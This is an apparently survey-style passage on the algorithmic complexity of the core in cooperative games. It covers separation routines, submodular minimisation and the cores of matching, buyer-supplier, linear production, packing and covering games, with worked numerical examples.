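If some division of the players into separate coalitions earns more than v(N), the core is empty, because a division is a special case of balanced weights in which every weight is 0 or 1. Checking only divisions is simpler than checking the full Bondareva–Shapley condition, but Bachrach and colleagues point out that the core can be empty even when no division earns more than v(N). In the triangle game, the best division is a pair and a single player, which earns 1, no more than v(N). The core is still empty because fractional weights give a total ½ above v(N).

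The gap can be much wider in larger games. A game is superadditive if two disjoint coalitions never lose by merging. Bachrach and colleagues show that the cost of stability in a superadditive game is at most (√n − 1)v(N), and that this bound cannot be improved by much for large n. With 100 players, the extra money needed may therefore be up to nine times what the group earns. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) instead uses the ratio of the required total to v(N), which is 3/2 for the triangle.

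### What different kinds of routine can do

The phrase "a separation oracle for the core" doesn't specify which vectors the routine takes as input, and people sometimes use it for a plain membership test. So far, the routine has had to handle every vector x, because the minimisation visits points with different totals.

Suppose instead that the routine works only when x(N) = v(N). We can still separate from the core, because any x with the wrong total violates one of the two inequalities that make up this equation. By the strong equivalence theorem, we can then decide whether the core is empty, find a core allocation if there is one, and optimise over the core. This requires the more elaborate method for flat polyhedra, because there is no longer an obvious ball. If the core is empty, the returned coalitions still yield balanced weights that prove it.

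Such a routine does not, in general, give the minimum m. To see this, take a superadditive game on a set A of players for which v(A) is easy to compute but core membership is hard to test. Add the three players of the triangle game, and suppose that players from the two groups gain nothing by cooperating. When the payoffs add up to v(N), a violated coalition is always easy to find:

- If the triangle players receive at most 1 in total, some pair of them receives at most ⅔.
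- If they receive more than 1, the players in A receive less than v(A), so A itself is violated.

The restricted routine is therefore fast, and the core is empty. But if each triangle player gets ½ and A receives v(A), no pair of triangle players is violated, and the total exceeds v(N) by ½. Finding a violated coalition at such a point means testing core membership in the original game on A, which is hard.

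A yes/no test for violated coalitions gives a separation routine for the polyhedron P if it can be run on any vector, because raising a payoff can never cause a violation. Suppose the test reports that some coalition is violated at x. The routine goes through the players one at a time and raises each player's payoff so far that no coalition containing that player could be violated. If the test still reports a violation, the payoff stays raised. Otherwise, the routine restores it. At the end, a violated coalition cannot contain any player whose payoff is still raised, and it must contain everyone else. The players with their original payoffs therefore form a violated coalition, which the routine finds with n further tests.

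In the triangle game at the equal split, we first raise player 1's payoff. The coalition {2, 3} is still underpaid, so we keep player 1's payoff raised. Raising player 2's payoff as well removes the violation, so we return it to its original value. The same happens with player 3, which leaves {2, 3} as the underpaid coalition.

The trick fails if the test accepts only vectors with total v(N), since raising one payoff then means lowering another. Such a test may reveal little about the core. For example, suppose two players can earn 1 together, player 1 can earn a alone, and player 2 can earn 1 − a alone, so the core is the single point (a, 1 − a). If a can be any number between 0 and 1 with six decimal places, a method that relies only on the test may have to try about a million splits, and each further decimal place multiplies that number by ten.

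| What the routine does | Tests membership | Decides whether the core is empty | Finds the minimum m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a violated coalition at every x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds a violated coalition when x(N) = v(N) | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Answers yes or no at every x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers yes or no when x(N) = v(N) | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |

The table assumes that v(N) is known and that every answer takes polynomial time.

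*On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (2012) considers a cost-sharing game with even less information, where the algorithm does not know what any coalition would pay on its own. It can only propose a division of the cost and learn whether the division is in the core and, if not, which constraint it violates. This is enough to find a core allocation, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Suppose the proposal x violates coalition S's constraint. Then S would pay less than x(S) on its own, so every core allocation y satisfies y(S) < x(S). This inequality gives a cut through x, which is all the ellipsoid method needs when x is the centre of the current ellipsoid. If the total is wrong, the algorithm must also be told whether it is too high or too low. Otherwise, even a one-player game, which amounts to finding an unknown rational number, could take exponentially many proposals.

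### When v(N) is hard to compute

Only the final comparison with m uses v(N), so if v(N) is hard to compute, that comparison can be the only hard part of the minimisation method.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, describe a game by listing only the coalitions that create extra value by cooperating. For instance, two delivery companies that operate in different cities gain nothing from a merger, so the list can omit their coalition. Any other coalition is worth the most it can earn by splitting into non-overlapping coalitions from the list, where single players who are not listed count as worth 0. A violated coalition is easy to find in these games because it is enough to check the listed ones. If any coalition receives less than its value, at least one of the listed coalitions into which it splits must also receive less than its value.

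Even so, deciding whether the core is non-empty is NP-complete. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by a reduction from the exact cover problem. Given a set E of 3t elements and a collection of triples from E, the question is whether t of the triples cover E without overlapping. In the corresponding game, the players are the elements of E and two others, a and b. Each triple in the collection is worth 3, and the three coalitions E ∪ {a}, E ∪ {b} and {a, b} are worth 6t each.

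If there is an exact cover, the players in E can earn 3t by themselves. Together with the 6t from {a, b}, this makes v(N) = 9t. Paying 1 to each element and 3t each to a and b then gives a core allocation. If there is no exact cover, E earns less than 3t, and v(N) is less than 9t. But weight ½ on each of the three large coalitions is balanced and gives a total of 9t, so the core is empty. The proof uses the triangle game again, with E as one of the three players.

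In both cases the minimum m is 9t, and a linear program over the listed coalitions finds it quickly. It is hard to determine whether the players can earn that much. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time once v(N) is part of the input.

In these games, finding the most violated coalition can also be harder than finding some violated coalition. If every payoff is 0, the largest excess equals v(N), because no coalition is worth more than N. Computing the largest excess is therefore NP-hard, although it is easy to find a violated coalition by going through the list. In any game, a routine that finds the largest excess over all coalitions for every vector x can be used to compute v(N). If each payoff is −M for some M above 2V, N has the largest excess, which is v(N) + nM.

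Core membership can also be hard to test when the game's values are hard to compute, even if the core is known to be non-empty. In a buyer-supplier game, one player wants to buy a structure, such as a network connecting several factories, whose parts belong to different suppliers. The core of this game is never empty, but Dimitrov and Plaxton prove that if the cheapest structure cannot be found in polynomial time, core membership cannot be tested in polynomial time either. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the buyer's focus point price to within any fixed factor.

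## Separation routines for convex, matching and buyer-supplier games

For each game below, finding a violated coalition reduces to a standard problem such as minimum cut, maximum-weight matching or shortest path.

### Convex games

A game is convex if a player adds at least as much value to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. An equivalent condition is

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∩ T) + v(S ∪ T) for all coalitions S and T.

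*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) lists bankruptcy games among its examples of convex games. In these games, creditors share an estate too small to cover their claims, and a coalition's value is what is left, if anything, after everyone else has been paid in full.

Deng and Papadimitriou's game, in which cities divide the income from the highways that connect them, is also convex if no highway loses money. A city that joins a group adds the income from its highways to the cities already there, so enlarging the group never reduces what the new city adds. Suppose cities 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie in a line and the three highways between neighbours earn 3, 4 and 3. Then {1,2,3} is worth 7 and all four cities are worth 10.

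The core of a convex game is never empty. If the players arrive one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what they add to the players already there, the result is a core allocation. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the cities get 0, 3, 4 and 3. No coalition S can object, because by convexity each member's payoff is at least what that member would add to the earlier arrivals in S alone, and those additions sum to v(S).

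Maximising a linear function w·x over the core is just as quick. The players arrive in increasing order of their weights w_i, and each gets the value it adds. In any core allocation, the last k arrivals together get at most v(N) minus the value of the coalition of earlier arrivals, and this allocation gives them exactly that for every k. City 2, for example, gets the most, 10 − 3 = 7, when it arrives last.

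Testing a given allocation x is harder. Let f(S) = x(S) − v(S), which is minus the excess of S. Because v is convex, f satisfies

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∩ T) + f(S ∪ T).

A function with this property is called submodular. The coalition with the largest excess minimises f, so separating over the core of a convex game means minimising a submodular function. Checking only the pairs can miss a violated constraint. If the cities get 1, 2, 3 and 4, every pair gets at least its highway's income, but {1,2,3} gets 6 and could earn 7.

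### Minimising a submodular function

Optimising over the core is easy here but separating is not, so we need the half of the equivalence theorem that turns an optimisation routine into a separation routine. Grötschel and colleagues used it in 1981 to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for minimising submodular functions. Suppose f takes integer values between −B and B, with f(∅) = 0. (For a rational allocation, first multiply everything by a common denominator.) They test whether f is negative anywhere as follows.

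1. Let g(S) = f(S) + 2B|S|, where |S| is the number of players in S. Adding a player lowers f by at most 2B, so g never decreases when a coalition grows. It is still submodular.
2. Let Q be the set of vectors y ≥ 0 with y(S) ≤ g(S) for every S. Such a set is called a polymatroid. The value f(S) is negative exactly when 2B|S| > g(S), which means that the vector with every entry equal to 2B violates the inequality of S.
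3. Jack Edmonds had shown that a greedy algorithm maximises any linear function over Q. It takes the coordinates in decreasing order of weight, sets each one to the amount by which g rises when that player joins, and leaves coordinates with negative weight at 0.
4. By the strong version of the equivalence theorem, this optimisation routine yields an exact separation routine for Q. Applied to the vector (2B, …, 2B), it either confirms that f is never negative or returns a facet of Q that the vector violates, and that facet gives a coalition with f(S) < 0.

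In the highway example with payoffs (1, 2, 3, 4), B = 6 is large enough. For {1,2,3}, g is −1 + 36 = 35. The first three entries of (12, 12, 12, 12) sum to 36, which exceeds 35, so this vector lies outside Q. To find the minimum of f rather than just a negative value, one shifts f by a constant and bisects.

The theorem also covers minimisation over a restricted family of coalitions, provided the family contains the union and intersection of any two of its members. The coalitions that contain player i but not player j form such a family. Maggiorano and colleagues minimise over this family for every pair i, j to find the worst coalition other than the empty one and N, as the least core requires.

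Later algorithms apply cutting planes more directly, through a convex function that Lovász introduced in 1983. For a point y in the cube [0,1]ⁿ, let f̂(y) be the largest value of a·y over all vectors a with a(S) ≤ f(S) for every S and a(N) = f(N). The function f̂ equals f(S) at the corner of the cube with ones for the members of S and zeros elsewhere, and its minimum over the cube equals the minimum of f. The greedy algorithm finds the best a by adding the players in decreasing order of y and setting each player's entry to the change in f when that player is added. This a is the slope of f̂ at y, which gives the next cut.

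With payoffs (1, 2, 3, 4) and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the changes in f are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Their running totals, 1, 0, −1 and 0, are the values of f on the first one, two, three and four cities. The third total is negative, so cities 1, 2 and 3 form a violated coalition. With an unlucky order, finding a violated coalition would take more cuts.

Combinatorial algorithms without the ellipsoid method followed around 2000. The current record-holding algorithm, from Ene and Nguyen's (2026) *A Faster Strongly Polynomial Time Algorithm for Submodular Function Minimization*, combines the two approaches. It uses on the order of n² log n evaluations of f and, up to logarithmic factors, n³ other operations. The previous best polynomial-time bounds independent of the size of the values were n³ log n evaluations and n⁴ log n other operations.

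Their algorithm keeps a list of implications of the form "every minimiser that contains u also contains z". When the cuts have made the search region very thin in some direction, a combination of the vectors a nearly cancels, and the algorithm can derive a new implication from this. If players imply each other, every minimiser contains either all or none of them, so the algorithm merges them into one player. Earlier methods restarted the cutting planes after a merger. Ene and Nguyen keep the old cuts, so the whole run needs about n log n cuts at n evaluations each, or about n² log n evaluations in total. This is a factor of n above the lower bound for deterministic algorithms, which is about n log n evaluations.

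### Highway income and minimum cuts

For the highway game, Deng and Papadimitriou replace general submodular minimisation with a single flow computation. These games are also called induced-subgraph games, because a coalition earns the total weight of the subgraph on its members. Assume no payoff is negative, since a city with a negative payoff would be a violated coalition on its own. Build a network with

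- an arc from the source to each highway, with the highway's income as its capacity,
- arcs of unlimited capacity from each highway to the two cities it connects, and
- an arc from each city i to the sink, with capacity x_i.

The arcs out of the source have total capacity v(N), and so do the arcs into the sink. A flow of value v(N) therefore splits each highway's income between its two ends so that every city receives exactly its payoff. Such a split exists if and only if x is in the core.

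One direction holds because the cities in S receive at least the whole income of the highways among them. The other direction uses cuts in which S is the set of cities on the source's side. If such a cut has finite capacity, a highway can be on the source's side only if both of its cities are. The smallest capacity of such a cut is x(S) for the arcs from S to the sink, plus v(N) − v(S) for the highways that are not inside S. This equals v(N) minus the excess of S, so a minimum cut gives a coalition with the largest excess.

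With payoffs (1, 2, 3, 4), the first highway's income of 3 exactly covers cities 1 and 2. The second highway has an income of 4 and connects cities 2 and 3, but city 3 can take only 3 units. The third highway sends its 3 units to city 4. So the maximum flow is 9 rather than 10, and the minimum cut puts cities 1, 2 and 3 on the source's side.

If no highway loses money, splitting each highway's income equally between the two players it connects gives a core allocation, which here is (1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5). Deng and Papadimitriou show that this allocation is also the game's Shapley value, which pays each player their average contribution over all orders of arrival. At this allocation, the excess of S is minus half the income of the highways that connect S to the rest. If highways can lose money, this excess can be positive, and core membership becomes coNP-complete.

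### Matching games

In a matching game, unlike in the highway game, checking pairs of players is enough. *Computing the Nucleon of Matching Games* (Aziz and Csáji, 2026) gives the argument. Suppose no payoff is negative and x_i + x_j ≥ w(ij) for every edge ij, where w(ij) is the edge's weight. For any coalition S, take a maximum-weight matching among its members and add up the inequalities for the matching's edges. The left side is at most x(S), because no player is in two edges and no payoff is negative. The right side is v(S), so x(S) ≥ v(S).

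With n players and m edges, a membership test therefore takes n + m comparisons, plus one matching computation for v(N). The heaviest-matching method described earlier finds the coalition with the largest excess, which may contain several pairs. But the n + m inequalities and the equation x(N) = v(N) describe the entire core, so one can write out the linear program without a separation oracle. Biró, Kern and colleagues (2015) note in *The Stable Fixtures Problem with Payments* that an earlier paper by three of them also avoids the ellipsoid method. The earlier paper's algorithm finds a core allocation, or shows that there is none, in O(nm + n² log n) time.

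### Players with two partners

Biró and colleagues were interested in football teams that each want to arrange a certain number of friendly games in the off-season. In general, player i can have up to b_i partners, and each edge can be used at most once. The value of a coalition is the largest total weight of a set of edges among its members that respects these limits.

When players can have two partners, checking pairs is not enough. In a game with two separate triangles, where every edge is worth 1 and every player can have two partners, each triangle earns 3. If the players of one triangle get ½ each and those of the other get 1.5 each, every pair receives at least 1, but the first triangle receives only 1.5, although it can earn 3.

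If all limits are 1 or 2, the edges that a coalition uses form separate paths and cycles, since no player is in more than two of them. An underpaid coalition must contain an underpaid path or cycle. So besides x(N) = v(N), the core needs only the constraints

- x(C) ≥ w(C) for every cycle C whose players all have limit 2, and
- x(P) ≥ w(P) for every path P whose inner players all have limit 2. (A single player counts as a path of weight 0.)

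There can still be exponentially many paths and cycles. Biró and colleagues search the cycles by moving the payoffs from players to edges, giving each edge ij the amount p(ij) = (x_i + x_j)/2. Each player on a cycle C contributes half of their payoff to each of two edges, so p(C) = x(C), and the players on C together receive less than w(C) exactly when w(C)/p(C) > 1. Finding the cycle with the largest such ratio is the tramp steamer problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

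#### The flaw in the path step

To check the paths, Biró and colleagues used shortest paths in a layered graph. They fixed two endpoints and a length k, made k − 1 copies of the players with limit 2, and directed every edge from one layer to the next. Each edge's length was its share of the payoffs minus its weight. A route of negative total length was supposed to indicate a path whose players together receive less than its weight.

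A route through the layers may visit copies of the same player more than once. Biró and colleagues argued that such a route consists of a path plus some cycles. They had already checked the cycles, so removing them could not make the route longer. In 2024, Sanità and Verberk found a gap in this argument. A route can also go along an edge and straight back, which is not a cycle and counts the edge's weight twice, although a coalition can use the edge only once.

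Their counterexample has a player u at the centre with neighbours s, v and t. The numbers in the following version give the same totals as theirs. The edges su, uv and ut are worth 1, 9 and 3. Players u and v can each have two partners, and s and t can each have one. Player u does best by partnering with v and t, so v(N) = 12. Let s, u, v and t receive 0, 2, 8 and 2.

| Route | Payoffs | Weight |
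|---|---|---|
| s–u–v | 10 | 10 |
| s–u–t | 4 | 4 |
| v–u–t | 12 | 12 |
| s–u–v–u–t | 14 | 22 |

The three paths in the table get exactly what they can earn, and each single edge gets 1 more than its weight. The allocation is therefore in the core. But the last route has length 14 − 22 = −8, so the layered graph falsely indicates a violation.

#### The repair

Sanità and Verberk turn the path search into another search for a best-ratio cycle. They check single players and edges directly. For longer paths, they take each pair of endpoints s and t, keep only s, t and the players with limit 2, and add an edge st of weight 0, replacing any original edge st. An underpaid path from s to t then becomes a cycle with the same weight and payoffs, so the cycle's ratio is above 1.

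They must also ensure that every cycle with a ratio above 1 comes from such a path. If s and t both have limit 2, any such cycle that avoids the new edge would be an underpaid cycle of the original game, and the cycle test has already ruled those out. If s has limit 1, a cycle might pass through s along two original edges, which cannot be used together. To prevent this, Sanità and Verberk delete all edges at s except st and one other, and repeat the search for each choice of the other edge. They do the same at t if its limit is 1. In the worst case, this takes on the order of n⁴ searches.

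In the example, the cycle for s and t consists of su, ut and the new edge. Its weight is 4 and its payoffs total 4, so the ratio is 1. Player v has only one edge left in this graph, so no cycle can include the detour through v.

The cycle with the best ratio need not belong to the coalition with the largest excess. A single heaviest-matching computation finds the coalition with the largest excess, again assuming non-negative payoffs. Each player with limit 2 becomes two vertices, one for each partnership, joined by an edge of weight x_i that stands for leaving the player out. A player with limit 1 gets one vertex and a spare neighbour instead. Each original edge ij becomes two further vertices joined by an edge of weight w(ij). One of them is connected to the vertices of i and the other to those of j, also by edges of weight w(ij). If the partnership is not used, the matching contains the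 middle edge, which contributes w(ij). If it is used, the matching contains one outer edge on each side, for a total of 2w(ij). The weight of the heaviest matching is therefore a constant plus the largest excess. The construction does not extend to three partners, because one edge can block only two of a player's three vertices.

#### Stable arrangements

Biró and colleagues also give a way to find some core allocations without separation, whatever the limits on the number of partners. An arrangement specifies who partners whom and how each pair splits its edge's weight. Two players who are not partners can upset it if their edge is worth more than the total they would give up to make room for it. Each player would give up its smallest share from any current partnership, or 0 if it still has room for another partner. If no two players can upset the arrangement, the players' total payoffs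 form a core allocation.

Their algorithm finds a stable arrangement, if one exists, in O(n²m log(n²/m)) time. A stable arrangement always exists when the players form two groups and partner only across them. This is why a core allocation can be easy to find even in games where players can have three partners, although it is hard to test whether a given allocation is in the core.

In other graphs, the core can be non-empty even when no arrangement is stable. Suppose three players s₁, s₂ and s₃, each with limit 2, form a triangle with edges worth 1, and a fourth player u, with limit 1, has edges worth 1 to s₂ and s₃. The allocation that gives 1 to each player in the triangle and 0 to u is in the core, but Biró and colleagues show that this game has no stable arrangement.

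### Short linear programs and oracles

The ellipsoid method can optimise over the core of the two-partner game using a separation routine. Sanità and Verberk asked whether a linear program of polynomial size could do the same. Such a program, called a compact extended formulation, may use extra variables, as long as the payoff vectors that can be completed to a feasible solution are exactly those in the core.

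The separation routine relies on the fact that a graph has no cycle with a ratio above 1 exactly when it has no cycle of negative total cost, where the cost of edge ij is c(ij) = (x_i + x_j)/2 − w(ij).

1. Consider all non-negative combinations z of cycles, with an entry z(e) for each edge e. A theorem of Paul Seymour describes them by inequalities: z ≥ 0, and in every cut, no edge's entry exceeds the sum of the others. There is a negative cycle exactly when c·z < 0 for some such z.
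2. There are exponentially many cuts. But for a fixed edge e = uv, the condition requires every cut between u and v in the rest of the graph to have a capacity of at least z(e). By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this means that the rest of the graph can carry a flow of z(e) from u to v. Variables for one flow per edge therefore replace all the cuts.
3. The test now asks whether c·z ≥ 0 for every feasible z. This cannot go into a linear program for x directly, because c depends on x and the products c·z would not be linear. By duality, however, the condition holds exactly when the dual program has a feasible solution. In the dual, c appears only on the right-hand side of the inequalities, so the entries of x can be variables too.

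Writing down these dual constraints for every graph in the path and cycle searches produces a polynomial but large number of constraints, on the order of n⁴m². For 20 players and all 190 possible edges, n⁴m² is about 5.8 billion, while there are only about a million coalitions. For 50 players and all possible edges, it is about 10^13, compared with about 10^15 coalitions.

A compact linear program always yields a fast separation routine, since one can fix x and test whether the remaining variables have a solution. If they do not, duality gives a violated inequality. The converse fails for the perfect matching polytope. It has a fast separation routine, which looks for a smallest odd cut, but Thomas Rothvoss proved that every linear program for it needs exponentially many inequalities, even with extra variables. So for some polytopes, a separation oracle allows linear programming in polynomial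 time even though any explicit program is exponentially large.

The core of a matching game is much simpler than the polytope of matchings that defines the game's values. The core's n + m inequalities are also the constraints of a dual linear program, and when the core is non-empty, it is the set of optimal solutions to that program. *On the Core of the b-Matching Game* (2025) notes that when players can have several partners, the dual solutions can leave out part of the core.

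### Buyer-supplier games

In the buyer-supplier games of the previous section, let U be the set of suppliers, each of whom owns one possible part of the structure, and let M be the most the buyer will spend. For a set A of suppliers, let c(A) be the cost of the cheapest structure they can provide, or M if buying nothing is better. The coalition of the buyer and A is worth M − c(A), and any coalition without the buyer is worth 0.

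Dimitrov and Plaxton start from a description of the core by Shapley and Shubik. No payoff is negative, the payoffs add up to M − c(U), and

x(A) ≤ c(U∖A) − c(U) for every set A of suppliers.

The right-hand side is the buyer's extra cost if all the suppliers in A withdraw. Together, these suppliers cannot earn more than this, or the buyer and the other suppliers would do better without them. Paying the whole surplus to the buyer satisfies every inequality, so the core is never empty.

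Their separation routine solves the buyer's problem twice:

1. Check the signs and the total.
2. Find a cheapest structure F at the suppliers' actual costs. If a supplier outside F has a positive payoff, return that supplier's inequality, since the buyer can do without them at no extra cost.
3. Add each supplier's payoff to their cost and find a cheapest structure F′ at these higher prices. If F′ is cheaper than F at these prices, return the inequality of the suppliers in F but not in F′. Otherwise, x is in the core.

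Suppose the buyer wants to connect two factories and M is 10. Suppliers a and b each own half of one route, at costs of 2 and 3, and supplier e owns a direct link that costs 7. The cheapest route is through a and b, for 5. Let a and b each have a payoff of 1.5, which leaves 2 for the buyer. Each payoff is within its individual limit, since losing either supplier would cost the buyer 2. But when the payoffs are added to the costs, the route through a and b costs 8, more than the direct link, so step 3 returns the inequality for {a, b}, which they violate because they get 3 together and may get at most 2. The violated coalition consists of the buyer and e, who can earn 10 − 7 = 3 together but get only 2.

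In general, the buyer and the suppliers in F′ form the coalition with the largest excess, because F′ minimises cost plus payoffs. The routine runs in polynomial time if one can solve the buyer's problem in polynomial time for all non-negative supplier costs. One can then optimise any linear function over the core and compute the buyer's focus point price. In the example, this price is 2, because the buyer's core payoff lies between 3 and 5.

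The core is simpler for spanning trees. Removing two edges of a cheapest tree from the graph raises the cost by at least as much as the two separate removals combined. The limits on single suppliers therefore imply all the others, and a linear program of polynomial size describes the core. A slight extension of Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a cheapest tree by adding edges in order of cost, finds these limits. When the algorithm rejects an edge because it would close a cycle, that edge is the cheapest replacement for every tree edge on the cycle that does not yet have a replacement.

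Dimitrov and Plaxton derive their hardness result from the converse, that a fast separation routine for the core yields a fast algorithm for the buyer's problem. This holds for classes of problems closed under raising costs, removing suppliers and adding duplicate suppliers. With a separation routine, one can compute the buyer's focus point price, which is 0 exactly when no supplier is part of every cheapest structure.

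To find a cheapest structure, the algorithm first gives every supplier a duplicate with the same cost, so that no supplier is indispensable. It then takes the suppliers one at a time, removes the duplicate and computes the focus point price. If the price is positive, that supplier has become indispensable, so the algorithm keeps the supplier and restores the duplicate. If the price is 0, some cheapest structure does not use the supplier, so it removes the supplier too. The original suppliers left at the end form a cheapest structure.

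## Games whose core is given by a dual linear program

In a matching game, a short dual linear program describes the whole core, so there is no need to search for violated coalitions. Many other games have cores that can be described this way. The idea comes from economic models of production, in which the dual variables are prices.

### Linear production games

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, considered players who pool resources to make goods that sell at fixed market prices. Player i owns a bundle bⁱ of resources, and b(S) is the sum of the bundles in coalition S. Column j of a matrix A lists the resources needed for one unit of good j, which sells for c_j. A coalition then earns

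v(S) = max c·z subject to Az ≤ b(S) and z ≥ 0.

By duality, v(S) is the smallest value of y·b(S) over all resource prices y ≥ 0 with yA ≥ c. The constraint yA ≥ c means that each good sells for no more than its resources cost. The coalition S appears only in the objective, so prices that are feasible for one coalition are feasible for all.

Let y* be optimal prices for N, and let each player i receive the value of their own bundle, x_i = y*·bⁱ. These payoffs add up to y*·b(N) = v(N). For every coalition S, y* is feasible but perhaps not optimal, so v(S) ≤ y*·b(S) = x(S). The core is therefore never empty, and solving one linear program gives a core allocation.

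The core can also contain allocations that no optimal prices produce. Suppose a pair of gloves sells for 1, player 1 owns two left gloves, and player 2 owns one right glove. Neither can earn anything alone, so every split of the 1 they earn together is in the core. But one left glove is spare, so the only optimal prices are 0 for a left glove and 1 for a right glove, which give player 2 everything.

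Owen studied markets with several copies of each player. With two copies of each glove owner, either owner of left gloves can supply both owners of right gloves, so the other is dispensable and gets nothing. Only the price allocation remains. Owen proved that finitely many copies are enough to leave only price allocations in non-degenerate cases, but in degenerate cases the core may approach them only in the limit.

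Kalai and Zemel identified network flow games in which every core allocation comes from a dual solution, even without copies of the players, in *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* (1982). Samet and Zemel's *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* (1984) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this property. When the property fails, testing whether an allocation is in the core can be hard even though finding one core allocation is easy, as in flow games with arbitrary capacities.

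### Packing games

A packing game has a list of activities. Activity i involves a set S_i of players and earns c_i > 0. Players must carry out an activity in full or not at all, and no player can take part in two activities. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the most it can earn from activities that involve only its members. In a matching game, the activities are the edges of a graph.

For the grand coalition N, this is an integer program with a variable y_i for each activity, equal to 1 if the activity takes place and 0 if not. For each player, the variables of the activities that involve the player may add up to at most 1. The linear relaxation keeps these constraints but allows fractional y_i. Its dual is to

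minimise x(N) subject to x(S_i) ≥ c_i for every activity i, and x ≥ 0.

Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi proved in *Algorithmic Aspects of the Core of Combinatorial Optimization Games* (1999) that the core is non-empty if and only if the relaxation has an integer optimal solution. When it does, the core is the set of optimal dual solutions.

1. A vector x with x(N) = v(N) is in the core exactly when it is feasible for the dual. If x is in the core, no payoff is negative, because a single player can always do nothing and earn 0. Also, x(S_i) ≥ v(S_i) ≥ c_i. Conversely, if x is feasible for the dual, the argument for matching games carries over: the activities that earn v(S) do not overlap, so adding up their inequalities gives x(S) ≥ v(S).
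2. Let L be the optimal value of the relaxation. By duality, L is the smallest total of any feasible dual vector. Since the relaxation only adds possibilities, v(N) ≤ L.
3. If v(N) = L, the feasible dual vectors with total v(N) are the optimal dual solutions, and there is at least one. If v(N) < L, every feasible dual vector costs more than the players earn, so the core is empty. The two values agree exactly when some integer solution is optimal for the relaxation.

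Suppose five players form a ring and any two neighbours can earn 1 as a pair. Only two pairs can form at once, so v(N) = 2. Giving every edge weight ½ is feasible in the relaxation and giving every player a payoff of ½ is feasible in the dual. Both total 2.5, so the relaxation's optimum L is 2.5, and the core is empty because L exceeds v(N). In a ring of 2k + 1 players, v(N) is k and L is k + ½.

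In a ring of six players, three pairs can form, so v(N) = 3, and giving each player ½ shows that L is also 3. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} receive 3 in total and each must get at least 1, so each gets exactly 1. The same holds for {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,1}. The payoffs must therefore alternate between t and 1 − t around the ring, where t can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Covering games

In a covering game, players share the cost of facilities. Facility j costs d_j and serves a set T_j of players, and v(S) is the lowest total cost of facilities that serve everyone in S. The theorem holds here too. An allocation is in the core when no payment is negative and the players in each T_j together pay at most d_j. The core is non-empty exactly when the relaxation of the grand coalition's problem has an integer optimal solution.

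If all values and costs are 1, a packing game can be turned into a covering game by making each activity a player and each player a facility. The linear relaxations of the two games are then duals of each other. Deng, Ibaraki and Nagamochi show in *Some Duality Properties of Combinatorial Optimization Games* that if the covering game is totally balanced, so is the packing game, but the converse fails. A game is totally balanced if every coalition, treated as a separate game, has a non-empty core. For a counterexample to the converse, suppose each of three players can earn 1 alone, and each pair can also earn 1. The packing game is totally balanced because everyone can work alone. In the covering game, the three pairs become players, and this coalition has an empty core because any two of them can share one facility, but all three together need two.

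### Six problems on graphs

**Maximum flow.** Each player owns an arc of capacity 1 in a network, and v(S) is the largest number of arc-disjoint paths from source to sink that S can form. By Menger's theorem, this number equals the smallest number of arcs in a cut, so paying 1 to each arc of a minimum cut gives a core allocation, and the core is never empty. Kalai and Zemel showed that every core allocation is a convex combination of these. Each path is an activity, and there may be exponentially many, but we can find one that receives less than 1, if any exists, by computing a shortest path with the payoffs as arc lengths.

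In the matching game, the players are the vertices of a graph and every edge is worth 1. Deng and colleagues show that the core is non-empty exactly when the vertices can be split into two parts such that the first has a vertex cover W (a set of vertices touching all its edges) no larger than its largest matching, the second has a perfect matching, and every edge between the parts touches W. Paying 1 to each vertex in W, ½ to each vertex in the second part and 0 to the rest then gives a core allocation. For example, if there are four players and any two can pair up, each gets ½.

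**Vertex cover.** The players are the edges of a graph, and v(S) is the size of the smallest vertex cover for the edges in S. The core is non-empty exactly when the smallest vertex cover of the whole graph is the same size as its largest matching. Finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, but this condition can be tested in polynomial time. A cover as small as the largest matching must contain exactly one end of each matching edge and no other vertices. These ends must also touch all the other edges. Each edge restricts at most two of the choices, so choosing the ends is a 2-satisfiability problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. If it has a solution, v(N) is the size of the matching, and charging 1 to each matching edge gives a core allocation. If not, the core is empty and there is no need to compute v(N).

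In the edge cover game, the players are vertices, and v(S) is the smallest number of edges that touch every vertex in S. An allocation x is in the core exactly when the allocation with payoffs 1 − x_i is in the core of the matching game on the same graph.

In the independent set game, the players are the edges of a graph, and a coalition can use a vertex only if it owns all the edges at that vertex. The coalition's value is the size of the largest independent set among the vertices it can use. The core is non-empty exactly when the graph's largest independent set is as large as its smallest edge cover, and it then consists of the convex combinations of smallest edge covers.

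In the colouring game, the players are the vertices of a graph, and v(S) is the smallest number of colours needed to colour S so that no two neighbours share a colour. The facilities are the independent sets, each of which can be coloured with one colour.

The table gives the complexity of the three core questions, assuming for edge covers and independent sets that every vertex has an edge.

| Game | Core non-empty | Membership | Non-emptiness | Finding an allocation |
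|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, unit capacities | always | polynomial | trivial | polynomial |
| Matching | sometimes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Vertex cover | sometimes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Edge cover | sometimes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Independent set | sometimes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Colouring | sometimes | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
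| Colouring, perfect graphs | always | polynomial | trivial | polynomial |

### Colouring and the return of separation

A payment vector is in the core of a colouring game when its total is the number of colours the graph needs and no independent set pays more than 1. The linear relaxation of the colouring problem is fractional colouring, so the core is non-empty exactly when the chromatic number equals the fractional chromatic number. For the cycle on five vertices, these numbers are 3 and 2.5, so the core is empty.

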